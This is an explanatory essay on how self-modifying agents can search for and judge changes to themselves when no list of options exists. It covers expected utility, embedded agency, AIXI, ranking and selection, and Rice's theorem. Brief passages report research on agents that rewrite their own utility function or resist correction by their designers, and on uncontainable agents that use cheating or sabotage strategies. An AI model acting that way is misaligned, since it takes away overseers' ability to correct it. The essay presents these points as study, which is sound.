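# Choosing self-modifications when the options cannot be listed in advance

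## Agents that can change themselves

A self-modification is an action by which an agent changes how it will later think, decide or act. The usual example is a computer program that rewrites its own source code. Other examples are a robot that swaps its processor for a faster one and, more crudely, a person who takes up a new method for remembering names. The subject belongs partly to decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose among its available actions, and partly to artificial intelligence, where engineers now build programs that edit themselves.

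An agent that tries to improve itself rarely has a list of possible improvements. It may have good reason to think that a faster planning method exists without having the method or even a description of it. Decision theory starts with a set of options and a way to value each. The agent has to produce both on its own, using only its current reasoning, which may be the part that needs improving.

In *SelfSearch* (2026), a single agent both carries out tasks and edits its own implementation. Each round of editing produces a new version of the agent and a record of how the change came about, and later rounds use these records. A survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), covers several other self-modifying agents, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps a branching archive of the coding agents it has generated. These systems have to devise their edits as they run.

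### Policies, utilities and options

An agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue a goal. Its policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does next. A chess program's policy, for example, takes the moves so far and returns the next move. Because a policy can depend on the whole history, an agent may behave differently on its hundredth day than on its first while still following the same policy.

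Utility is a number that expresses how good an outcome is by the agent's goal. Since an agent seldom knows for certain which outcome an action will bring, decision theorists work with expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent takes action $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking an umbrella keeps the walker dry but encumbered in any weather, which has a utility of 5. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine. The expected utility of taking the umbrella is 5, and that of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Under the standard rule of choosing the action with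 the highest expected utility, the walker should take the umbrella.

The example gives the walker two actions. These form the option set, the actions a decision rule chooses among. Most theories do little to explain where this set comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes how the statistician Leonard Savage, whose version of expected utility theory is among the best known, took as given a set of possible outcomes and a set of possible states of the world. He defined the available acts as all the functions from states to outcomes. With two kinds of weather and three outcomes (wet, dry and encumbered, dry and free), there are nine such functions, and "take the umbrella" is the one that assigns "dry and encumbered" to both kinds of weather. Because the acts are defined from the states and outcomes, omitting a state or an outcome also leaves a gap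 among the acts.

### What counts as a self-modification

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) adds self-modification to this framework by giving each action two parts, an ordinary action on the world and the name of a policy. At each step, the agent's current policy takes the history as input and returns such a pair. The environment receives the ordinary action and returns an observation, and the named policy makes the next choice. An agent that names its current policy every time does not change itself. In a companion model, the agent selects its next utility function, so a self-modification can change the agent's goal as well as how it pursues that goal.

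The definition is narrower than everyday usage because it excludes some ordinary learning. Many learning programs keep adjusting their estimates of which action works best, and their behaviour changes as they do so. Everitt and colleagues do not count this as self-modification, because the rule for adjusting the estimates was part of the policy from the start. The definition does include changes that are accidental or harmful. It covers a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code, and also a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer, since both events change the policy that governs what happens afterwards.

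The successor is the agent that exists after a self-modification. It may differ from its predecessor in one line of code or in almost everything.

Everitt and colleagues let their agent make any self-modification at any time, and they acknowledge that this overestimates what a real agent could do. This does not undermine their aim, which was to show that an agent that values the future in the right way will not change its behaviour for the worse. If that holds for an agent with unlimited power over itself, it should hold for a weaker one. But the model does not explain where good modifications come from, because it makes them all available from the start. They suggest the set of all computer programs as a natural set of policy names. The options then include both brilliant planning methods and useless ones, and the agent only has to pick. Real agents do not start with all these options because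 of how they are situated in the world.

### Alexei and Emmy

In *Embedded Agency*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) draw the contrast with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function that takes in button presses and returns pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can alter his brain and he can regard himself as indivisible and unchanging.

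Alexei can choose well by using what mathematicians call arg max, which means going through the possible inputs to a function and returning one that gives the highest value. Demski and Garrabrant's formal counterpart to Alexei is AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter that no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives more weight to those that a shorter program can produce, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) also compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, because its actions adapt to what it observes but its policy is fixed and nothing in the environment can overwrite it. Demski and Garrabrant call agents of this kind dualistic. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*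 (2025), this separation between agent and environment is still the typical assumption in single-agent reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards.

Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve, with no controller or screen between her and it, and her own decision is a fact about that world. The world is bigger than she is, so she cannot store an accurate model of it. She is made of the same material as everything around her, so her actions can change how she thinks. She can also damage herself or drift away from her original goals without intending to.

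Emmy is an embedded agent: part of the world she acts on, smaller than that world, and composed of parts that can change. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of such agents:

- they have no well-defined channels for input and output;
- they are smaller than their environment;
- they can reason about themselves and improve themselves;
- they consist of parts similar to those of the environment.

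Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating the listed features as separate, because they are closely connected. For instance, an agent can improve itself because it is made of parts.

Emmy's size matters most in the search for improvements. A complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of her, which alone would be as big as she is. She therefore cannot list all her possible successors and trace what each would do. Her composition also matters because it lets her actions change her own reasoning, as self-improvement requires. The lack of clear channels matters less. It causes the most trouble in puzzles where the environment contains copies of the agent or accurate predictions of it, although some of the same problems arise when an agent tries to predict its own altered self.

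Researchers have made progress on embedded versions of AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of one called reflective AIXI, which can reason about a world that contains agents like itself. They add that it still has unlimited computing power, so how it would treat repeated self-improvement is an open question. Such an agent already draws every consequence of its beliefs, so it would gain nothing from a faster or cleverer way of thinking, which is much of what a real program would have reason to change about itself.

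For an embedded agent, the distinction between changing itself and building something new is also less clear. The agent can make a tool, write a separate and more capable program, or learn and grow. Demski and Garrabrant argue that, to such an agent, its future self is just another part of the environment. "Successor" can therefore mean either a patched version of the old program or a new program that replaces it.

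### Four tasks in place of one

Alexei only has to pick the best input, but an agent without a list of inputs to pick from has several jobs to do. The economist Herbert Simon made this point about people and firms in his 1978 Nobel lecture. The classical model of choice assumes that the decision maker knows all the alternatives, knows or can compute their consequences, is certain how to evaluate those consequences, and can compare them using a consistent measure of utility. Simon argued that if the alternatives are not given, the decision maker has to search for them, so a theory of choice needs a theory of search. It also needs some way for the search to end.

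Simon's example was the sale of a house. The seller does not know how much the next offer will be, but knows it will be an offer and can tell a high one from a low one. An agent searching for a better version of itself does not know what kind of change it will find next. It might find a faster sorting routine or a new way of representing plans, and it may not be able to tell whether the change is an improvement. The agent therefore has two more tasks besides searching and deciding when to stop.

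One task is to represent changes that the agent has not thought of. Philosophers and economists call not having an option or possibility in mind at all "unawareness", as distinct from being unsure about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes people who do not realise that they might be missing something from people who at least suspect it. The first group cannot take the gap into account in their reasoning. The second can ask how likely it is that something useful lies outside their present view and how much it might be worth. An agent needs some answer to both questions before it can sensibly spend time looking.

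Finding turns that suspicion into a candidate, a specific self-modification that the agent can judge. An agent can also modify its method of finding candidates. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on self-improving systems, includes the "improver", the component that produces the modifications, among the things such a system can modify, along with its underlying model, the software around that model, and the environment in which it works. In *SelfSearch*, the agent that does the tasks also edits its own code, so one change to that code can affect its skill at both.

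The agent then has to judge whether becoming the candidate successor would serve its present goal better than staying as it is. This is Emmy's worry about how to be sure that she only changes herself in ways that help. The successor may be more capable than the agent judging it. One design, the Gödel machine, rewrites itself only after proving that the change raises expected utility. Other designs run the new version and look at the results.

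Deciding when to stop searching is hard because the search uses time, energy and computing power that the agent could put into its goal. The agent has to stop at some point to achieve anything else, but if it stops early it may miss a change whose benefits would have far outweighed the effort of the whole search.

Solving one of these tasks does not solve the others, but the tasks affect one another. Fewer candidates pass a stricter test, for example, so the agent has to search longer before it can adopt one. A faster search can produce more candidates than the agent has time to check.

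### A program with 1,000 hours left

For example, a program might have 1,000 hours of running time left and a job that earns 10 points an hour. Its utility is the number of points it has collected when the time runs out. If it only does the job, it ends with 10,000 points.

In any hour, the program may work on itself instead of earning points. It can read its own code, look for a change, check a change it has found, or apply one. A change may raise or lower the number of points it earns per hour, and a bad enough change could stop the program altogether. The resulting program can earn points only in the hours that remain.

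The program can read and edit all of its code, but it has no list of useful edits. At the start, it can describe two options for the next hour, working on the job or working on itself, but it cannot yet name any change that working on itself would produce.

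## Choosing from a known list by simulation

The program with 1,000 hours left would have a much easier task if it already had a list of rewrites. Suppose it has three, can apply only one, and knows how long each takes to apply and how fast the resulting program would earn points.

| Option | Hours to apply | Points per hour afterwards | Hours left to earn | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
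| Rewrite A | 5 | 11 | 995 | 10,945 |
| Rewrite B | 50 | 12 | 950 | 11,400 |
| Rewrite C | 300 | 14 | 700 | 9,800 |

The program should apply B. C would produce the fastest successor, but it takes so long to apply that the program would do better to make no change. The best choice depends on the time remaining. With fewer than 55 hours left, no rewrite saves as much time as it takes to apply. A is best between 55 and 545 hours, B between 545 and 1,800, and C beyond that.

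### What the method needs

The table is a small case of simulation-based optimisation, in which the chooser predicts the result of every option, scores each result and takes the option with the highest score. The method has four requirements:

- a fixed set of options, which here has four members, counting "no change";
- a model that predicts what follows from each option, here a subtraction and a multiplication;
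- a score that puts all the results on one scale, here points;
- computing power outside the thing being modelled, so that working out the answer does not use up what the options are competing for.

The usual notation for the last step is arg max:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in \{\text{none},\,A,\,B,\,C\}} U(a)$$

The maximum of $U$ is 11,400, and the arg max is B, the option that produces it. Two options can tie, so Everitt and colleagues define the arg max as the set of all options with the highest score and let the agent pick any of them.

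### Arg max over a lifetime of actions

The program makes one choice and knows the consequences. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, applies arg max to a long series of choices in a world it does not know. Demski and Garrabrant give its rule for choosing the action $a_k$ at step $k$, when the last step is $m$:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[r_k + \cdots + r_m\right] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\, =\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

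The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a computer program that might be the environment, and $U$ is the machine that runs it. The last sum covers every program that would output exactly the observations $o$ and rewards $r$ when given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. A program of $\ell(q)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each additional bit halves its weight. The square brackets contain the total reward from now through the final step, $m$. AIXI works backwards from step $m$, averaging over what it might observe and picking the best action at each step, until only the present action is left to choose.

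Even with only two possible actions, two possible responses and ten steps to go, AIXI would have to consider about a million sequences. For each one, it would have to check infinitely many programs, some of which never finish running. The computing power for this has to come from outside the world that AIXI acts on.

The formula also assumes that AIXI will make every later choice by the same rule, since each inner "max" stands for one of those choices. Fallenstein and Soares point out in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that AIXI assumes its future versions will maximise expected utility. Becoming a different kind of agent is not among its options. Its list of possible environments is infinite but also incomplete. The list includes only environments that meet a certain standard of computability, and according to *Embedded Universal Predictive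 Intelligence*, an environment that contains a second AIXI does not meet it.

### Noisy simulations of known designs

A real program would probably not know the totals in the table. It could estimate them by running a simulated copy of each version, but the results would vary between runs. Researchers in operations research, the mathematical study of how to run complex systems such as factories, call this problem ranking and selection. It goes back to the 1950s, when the options were medical treatments or varieties of grain. Hong, Fan and Luo (2020) describe the standard form in *Review on Ranking and Selection*. There are $k$ options, each with an unknown average performance, and the task is to use a limited number of samples to pick the option with the highest average.

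No finite number of samples can make the choice certain, so the usual aim is a stated probability of choosing correctly, such as 95%. If the number of samples is fixed in advance, even this is impossible to guarantee when the two best options may be arbitrarily close together. In 1954 the statistician Robert Bechhofer dealt with this difficulty by introducing an indifference zone, $\delta$, the smallest difference worth detecting. His procedure picks the best option with probability at least $1-\alpha$ whenever that option leads all the others by more than $\delta$. It takes the same number of samples, $n$, from every option and picks the one with the highest sample average. If the results of every option have the same known standard deviation $\sigma$, the number is

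$$n = \left\lceil \frac{2h^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up, and $h$ is a constant that depends on $\alpha$ and on the number of options.

For four options and a 95% guarantee, $h$ is about 2.06. Suppose that the simulated totals have a standard deviation of 1,000 points and that the program sets $\delta$ at 400. It then needs 54 runs of each version, or 216 in all. The guarantee applies because B leads A by 455 points, which is more than $\delta$. To detect differences of 200 points, the program would need 213 runs of each version, since halving $\delta$ roughly quadruples the number of runs. If it set $\delta$ at 500, B's lead would fall inside the indifference zone, and the program might well choose A. Bechhofer's procedure would still give it at least a 95% chance of choosing an option within 500 points of the best, which means A or B.

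Later procedures save samples by dropping an option once it has fallen clearly behind. C trails B by 1,600 points, so it would probably be dropped early. Some procedures work when the standard deviations are unknown, by estimating them from a first round of samples. Hong and colleagues describe one from 2016 that needs no indifference zone. It keeps sampling until only one option is left, which takes longer the closer the best two are.

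These methods work best on short lists. *A Review of Sequential Decision Making via Simulation* (2023) recommends simulating every option when there are few of them, often fewer than 100, and warns that worst-case guarantees may require impractically many samples. Hong and colleagues say the classic procedures are usually limited to about 500 options. Newer ones handle thousands or tens of thousands by spreading the work over many processors. But a design with three components and 50 choices for each already has 125,000 versions.

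Neither the 95% nor the $\delta$ comes from the problem. Chick, Li and Hong (2026), in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection*, argue that a decision maker who cares about the overall result should instead minimise the cost of sampling plus the expected loss from a wrong choice. In their example, one option is worth exactly 0 and the other has an unknown average value that is equally likely to be above or below 0. Each observation of the uncertain option costs 1 and has a standard deviation of 100,000. If the analyst must fix the number of observations in advance, the best number is 207 and the expected total cost is about 419. If the analyst can stop after any observation, the average number falls to about 119 and the expected total cost to 189.

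The resulting choice can look careless by the usual standard. With 207 observations, an analyst would choose wrongly about 39% of the time if the uncertain option were really worth 2,000. But the mistake would lose only 2,000, which is small compared with what is at stake if the true value is far from 0. Chick and colleagues calculate that 95% reliability at a difference of 2,000 would be worth paying for only if each observation cost less than about a thousandth of a unit.

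A program that simulates its own rewrites uses its working time to sample. If each run takes a quarter of an hour, the 216 runs take 54 hours. At B's rate, the program could earn 648 points in that time, which is more than the 455 points by which B beats A, so it would have done better to apply A at once. An analyst who compares factory layouts on a separate computer does not face this problem, because the analysis doesn't use the factory's working time.

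### The best program of a given length

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, set out to define the best possible agent for a world in which the environment itself runs the agent's program and can alter or destroy it. Their agent has no separate channel for actions and observations. At each step the environment takes the agent's current state and computes the next one, and utility depends on the whole sequence of states. The best agent is the initial program with the highest expected utility:

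$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\ell}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t})\right]$$

Here $\Pi^{\ell}$ is the set of all programs of at most $\ell$ bits, $\pi_{1:t}$ is the sequence of the agent's states up to step $t$, $u$ is utility, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The expectation uses $\rho$, a model of the environment that gives the probability of each next state.

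One of their illustrations uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent begins as a square of cells containing a pattern called its "heart", and its utility is 1 for every step the heart survives. Moving patterns from outside the square can destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart lasts longest on average, whether it survives by dodging, building a shield or turning into something else. The length limit applies only to the initial program, so the agent may grow afterwards.

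This model allows drastic self-modification, but the choice is still an arg max over a known set. The set of programs of up to 1,000 bits is finite, although it has about $2 \times 10^{301}$ members. The choice happens before the agent exists, and Orseau and Ring write that only the processes that define the initial program, such as its programmers, exercise genuine choice. This also lets them avoid the puzzles of an agent reasoning about itself. They value each program by what would happen if the environment ran it, and the best program may or may not reason about itself, depending on which works better.

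Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight" into $\rho$, the model of the universe that the calculation requires. Fallenstein and Soares note that the same formula describes the goal of a self-improving agent choosing its next version. That agent would have to make the comparison from inside the environment, with a small part of the environment's computing power.

### An agent free to become any other

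In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent makes the choice during its lifetime, by naming its next policy at every step. There are always more policies than names, because a policy specifies an action for every possible history, and the histories include the names already chosen. The named policies might therefore not include an optimal one. Everitt and colleagues prove that a name for an optimal policy can always be added, so they can assume that the agent's options include one.

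How such an agent should value its options depends on which utility function it uses to judge the future and which policy it expects to follow then.

| Type of agent | Utility function that judges the future | Policy it expects to act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either | Changes its goal to one that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | May damage itself without noticing |
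| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have then | Makes only harmless changes |

Their example is a chess program that receives a reward for winning. It finds a bug in the text interface it uses to enter moves. A certain command replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent issues the command, since it will then rate every future as perfect. An ignorant agent is indifferent to the command, because it predicts its later moves as if its policy could not change. A realistic agent foresees that its successor would have no reason to play well and would win less often. It judges that outcome by its present utility function, which values winning, so it does not issue the command.

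For the realistic agent, the value of taking action $a$ after history $h$ is

$$Q(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[u(h') + \gamma\, V^{\pi'}(h')\right]$$

where $h'$ is the history after the action and the next observation, $u$ is the present utility function, $\pi'$ is the policy that $a$ names, $V^{\pi'}(h')$ is the value of letting that policy carry on, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. The main theorem states that if the initial policy is optimal by this measure, every later policy the agent adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function.

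To prove this, suppose that the agent is about to adopt a successor that would act worse than the initial policy after some possible observation. Naming the initial policy instead would have a strictly higher value, so an optimal agent would not choose that successor. The same argument applies to the successor it does choose, and to each one after that. The result holds however the agent breaks ties. It covers only situations that the agent's choices can lead to, so a successor might still contain terrible instructions for situations that never arise.

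The theorem is reassuring about goals, but it offers little help to an agent looking for improvements, because the initial policy is already optimal. The model also leaves out thinking time. A successor that chose the same actions in half the time would have the same value, so the agent may adopt it but has no reason to. Everitt and colleagues also point out that a realistic agent resists correction if its designers gave it the wrong utility function. It may also turn itself into an agent that does not explore, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility by its present beliefs.

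### Agents that choose slightly wrongly

The theorem requires an agent that always chooses the very best option. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the model but allowed the agent to fall short of the best expected utility by a small amount, $\epsilon$. They found that the expected loss at step $t$, measured from that step onwards, can be as large as

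$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The second term is the most utility that could be lost, since each step is worth at most 1. The first term grows exponentially with time.

The reason is discounting. Seen from step 1, a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. The agent may therefore adopt a successor that is within $\epsilon$ of the best choice today but will do great harm later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the most an agent can obtain is 100. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the possible loss is about 0.03 after 100 steps and 1.5 after 500, and after 917 steps the agent may lose everything. With heavier discounting this happens sooner, after 66 steps when $\gamma = 0.9$.

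An agent that cannot modify itself, and whose choices are always within $\epsilon$ of the best, does not deteriorate in this way, because the same policy makes every decision and the limit on its errors applies each time. If an agent can modify itself, the limit applies only to the first version, and a much worse successor may make the later decisions.

Other kinds of imperfection are less dangerous. Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or too strong a preference for the near future. Their losses do not grow with time, because they reject any successor that would do worse by their own, nearly correct, standards. For example, if the utility function is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ per step, the loss is never more than $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2 out of 100 with the same numbers.

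The agent's reason for discounting determines how worrying the exponential result is. If later utility really matters less, the total loss, seen from the start, is never more than $\epsilon$. But designers often discount only to make the calculation manageable, and in that case Tětek and colleagues consider the deterioration a serious problem. The result describes a worst case; they construct an agent that comes close to the limit, but they do not argue that every imperfect agent would behave like it. Still, the result shows that a complete list of options is not enough to make self-modification safe, since any real program will choose imperfectly.

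### When there is no list

If the program had never thought of B, its table would contain only A, C and "no change", and arg max would return A. A is the best option in that table, but it is 455 points worse than B, and the calculation would not reveal the gap. A 95% guarantee from ranking and selection has the same limitation, because it covers only the options on the list.

The procedures also depend on the length of the list. Hong and Nelson, in *Selecting the best system when systems are revealed sequentially*, observed that all existing procedures assumed a complete set of options at the start, though in many situations the options appear one after another. In Bechhofer's formula, $h$ increases with the number of options, so the program would need 54 runs of each version if there were four versions, but more than 70 if there were ten. A program that does not know how many rewrites it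 will find cannot set the number of runs in advance. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also causes other problems.

The formal models also assume knowledge of consequences. Everitt and colleagues give their agent knowledge of how each action would change it, and they name learning about such effects as an important next step. A program cannot predict the effects of a rewrite it has not found, and even after finding one, it has to predict its own altered behaviour with only its existing computing power.

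Finally, the table omits the hours spent finding a rewrite. If finding B takes more than 116 hours, the program will earn less than the 10,000 points it would get by making no change. But the program can't calculate this limit until it has found B, because the limit depends on B's cost and earning rate.

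## Why useful changes cannot be listed in advance

The program would never overlook rewrite B if it could start with a complete list of the changes open to it. Writers who hold that an agent cannot list its possible improvements may mean any of five things:

- size: a complete list exists, but it is too long to go through;
- undecidability: a machine can print the list, but no general procedure picks out the useful entries;
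- no clear boundary: nothing settles what belongs on the list;
- missing concepts: the agent has no terms in which to describe some of the entries;
- change over time: each change the agent adopts alters which changes it can think of next.

Any of these problems can leave the agent without a usable list, but they need different remedies. Faster hardware helps when there are too many options to list, but not when the agent lacks a concept it needs to describe them.

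### Size

Suppose the program is 1,000 bytes long, about the length of a long paragraph. Each byte has 256 possible values, so there are $2^{8000}$ such programs, or about $10^{2408}$. A few lines of code could print them all in order, given enough time. If the program could print and check a billion of them every second, it would check $3.6 \times 10^{15}$ in its 1,000 hours. If each check took a quarter of an hour, like the simulated runs in the earlier example, it would check 4,000.

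The program could start by checking small changes to its current code. There are 255,000 ways to alter a single byte, about 32 billion ways to alter two, and about $2.8 \times 10^{15}$ ways to alter three. At a billion checks a second, it would take 765 hours to check the three-byte changes and more than 5,000 years to check the four-byte changes. A new planning method would probably need far more than four new bytes.

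Some large sets are easy to search, however. A thousand names can be arranged in about $4 \times 10^{2567}$ orders, far more than the number of 1,000-byte programs. An ordinary sorting program still finds the alphabetical order in fewer than 10,000 comparisons, because each comparison rules out many orders at once. Testing one program reveals less about the others. One wrong byte can stop a program from working, so one version's score may be a poor guide to that of an almost identical version. The size of the list matters less when the agent can learn more about the other entries from each one it tries.

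### Undecidability

A machine can list every program in order of length, starting with the shortest. If programs can be of any length, the list never ends, but every useful rewrite eventually appears on it. It is difficult to tell which programs on the list are useful rewrites.

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no general procedure can decide whether a program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. Behaviour here means the outputs a program gives for its inputs. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "if".

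The proof starts by supposing that a checker could always tell whether a program squares every number it receives. For any program $a$ and input $i$, we can write a new program $t$ that runs $a$ on $i$, ignores the result, and then returns the square of its own input. This program squares every number it receives if $a$ finishes on $i$, and otherwise never returns anything. Running the checker on $t$ would therefore tell us whether $a$ finishes on $i$. Alan Turing had already shown that no program can answer that question correctly in every case, so the checker cannot exist. A similar construction works for any other non-trivial behaviour.

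As a result, no general method can determine whether a rewritten program gives the same outputs as the original for every input. An agent that wants to speed itself up without changing its answers would need such a method.

Some undecidable sets of programs can still be listed. A machine can list all the programs that return 49 when given 7 by running every program side by side for more and more steps and printing each one that succeeds, although it may never be able to rule out a particular program that fails. But no machine can list exactly the programs that square every number, because no finite number of correct answers shows that a program will be right for every number.

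The theorem applies only to procedures that must be right about every program. A checker that may answer "don't know" can still be right about many programs, and programmers can keep to languages in which certain errors are easy to detect. Fox (2024), disputing an earlier result, also found that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait, such as being intelligent or moral.

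Schmidhuber (2003) replies more directly in *Gödel Machines*, defending his self-rewriting design. Rice's theorem is about functions with infinitely many possible inputs, but a machine with a limited lifetime will encounter only a limited number of events, so only a rewrite's handling of those events matters. The machine also doesn't have to calculate the exact utility of a change. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the brief time needed to install the change. The machine makes only the rewrites it can prove useful.

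A finite lifetime removes the impossibility, but finding the answer can still take a lot of computation. McCarthy (2006) described a finite version of Turing's result. A program D can always determine whether another program will finish within $n$ steps by running it for $n$ steps, but D cannot always do so in far fewer steps. If it could, a programmer could use D to build a program that does the opposite of what D predicts, finishing within $n$ steps when D predicts that it will run longer and running longer when D predicts that it will finish.

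The program with 1,000 hours might need to check whether a rewrite would crash within 900 hours of work. In the worst case, the check would take about 900 hours, leaving little time to use the result. Many real improvements, such as Schmidhuber's subroutine, are much easier to assess.

### No clear boundary

The figure of $2^{8000}$ covers only versions of the program's own code. The program might also get more done by keeping notes, moving to a faster computer, starting a second copy of itself or paying another program to do part of the job, all of which change what it can do afterwards. In Everitt and colleagues' model, a self-modification is easy to recognise because the agent makes it by naming a policy, but an embedded agent has no separate channel for actions on itself.

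The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a game of chess played in the real world to show how varied the options on such a list can be. A player who wants to win has options that aren't in the rules of chess, such as annoying the opponent, bribing the opponent with candy or the referees with money, switching pieces when nobody is looking, or sabotaging the cameras to make it look as if the opponent cheated.

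Yudkowsky calls a domain "rich" relative to our own intelligence if its search space is too large and irregular for us to find all the best strategies, and if what we know of its workings does not let us firmly rule out particular events or achievements. He thinks almost all real-world problems are rich, or may be for all we know, because most things in the world are connected to many others.

An agent in a rich domain may be "cognitively uncontainable", meaning that people cannot foresee all the strategies it might use. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work, contrasts this with tic-tac-toe, where a person who knows the basic strategies can force a draw even against a perfect player, as long as that player can act only through moves on the board. According to the entry, an uncontainable agent need not be smarter than the people watching it, because it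 may search a part of the space of strategies that people handle badly.

Whether the list of options has a limit depends partly on how one describes them. A computer can send only a limited number of different signals in an hour, so a list of those signals is finite, but nobody knows how to set a limit on the list of everything they might cause. Designers can impose a limit, for example by letting a program edit only one file, but the program then cannot make improvements that require changes elsewhere.

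### Missing concepts

Arbital gives the example of people in the 11th century who want to cool a house. They could understand a proposal to run cold river water over nearby surfaces. But if someone showed them a sketch of an air conditioner, without running one or explaining how it worked, they would not recognise it as a solution, because they would not know the facts it relies on.

The sketch would appear on a complete list of possible drawings, just as every future 1,000-byte program appears on the list of all $2^{8000}$ possible programs of that length, but someone reading the list of drawings would pass over it. An agent that lacks a concept can therefore still write an option down in some sufficiently basic notation, but it can't describe the option in terms that connect it with a goal, so it sees no reason to choose it.

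*Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018) distinguishes three kinds of novelty in evolving systems by what an observer must change to describe them. Some novelties fit the existing model, some require a change to the model, and some require a change to the meta-model, the framework in which the model is written. Suppose the program describes itself by a list of settings, including how many moves ahead it plans. Planning six moves ahead instead of five fits that description. Adding a memory of past plans requires a new setting. Splitting the job among several programs may require something other than a list of one program's settings.

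An agent may suspect that it lacks a concept without knowing which one, and formal models of unawareness try to represent that suspicion.

### Change over time

A program that cannot measure where its time goes has little reason to rewrite one routine rather than another. Once it adds a timer to each routine, it may discover that a single routine takes 90% of the time, which gives it reason to consider many ways of rewriting that routine. Those rewrites would not have stood out in a list made beforehand. The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for the possibilities that open up next, given what exists now.

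Kauffman and several economists have made the same point about business. *Economic Opportunity and Evolution* says that firms' products and abilities constantly create further possibilities, and that no algorithm can list the opportunities available to organisms. The economist Pavel Pelikan responded by appealing to stochastic causality. In *Economics for a creative world*, Koppl, Kauffman and colleagues (2015) replied that stochastic causality does not eliminate change that nobody can state in advance. They have a point, since a forecaster who assigns probabilities to particular outcomes must already have thought of them. The forecaster can still set aside some probability for "something else", but this does not describe what that might be.

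A self-improving agent also faces a purely logical difficulty. If it could write down today every idea that its cleverer successor will have, it would already have those ideas. It can, however, print the successor's code as one entry in a long list of programs without having any of those ideas.

### The uses of an engine block

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) argues from missing concepts and change over time that no algorithm can discover a truly new use for an object, and that general intelligence is therefore impossible on ordinary computers. These conclusions go well beyond the claim that useful changes cannot be listed in advance.

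Roli and colleagues give the example of an engine block. Its makers intended it to drive a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a wine rack with bottles in its cylinder bores, or a tool for cracking coconuts on one of its corners. Nobody can deduce one of these uses from another. The corners that crack a coconut, for example, don't matter to someone using the block as a paperweight. The uses also have no natural order, and the ones available to a given user depend on that user's goals, abilities and surroundings, which keep changing. Roli and colleagues call the number of uses "indefinite". It may or may not be infinite, but nobody can know the uses in advance.

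Roli and colleagues argue that an algorithm works by deduction from a fixed stock of objects, properties and operations, which they call its ontology. It can combine these in an enormous number of ways, much as a child can combine LEGO bricks. If the child also gets sticky tape and a cutter, the bricks no longer have a fixed set of shapes and joints, and the possible constructions no longer form a well-defined list. A planning program can deduce that an engine block will crack a coconut if its designers have told it that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. Roli and colleagues don't count this as discovering a new use, because the use was already implicit in that information.

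They extend the argument to a robot that moves about and learns. Its task is to open a coconut, and the only tool it has is the engine block. By moving at random, it may bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp, but it has no way to determine that this will be useful while "move to the left" will not. If the solution takes several coordinated steps, none of which brings visible progress, the robot can reach it only by luck. They argue that organisms differ because organisms build and maintain themselves and so have goals of their own, which make some features of the world matter to them.

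The examples support the claim about lists much better than the claim about discovery. People cannot list all the uses of a screwdriver either, but they still find new ones. *A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution* (2014) gives the example of someone tying a screwdriver to a stick to spear fish, then renting it out for 5% of the catch. An agent without a complete list of useful changes may therefore still find some of them.

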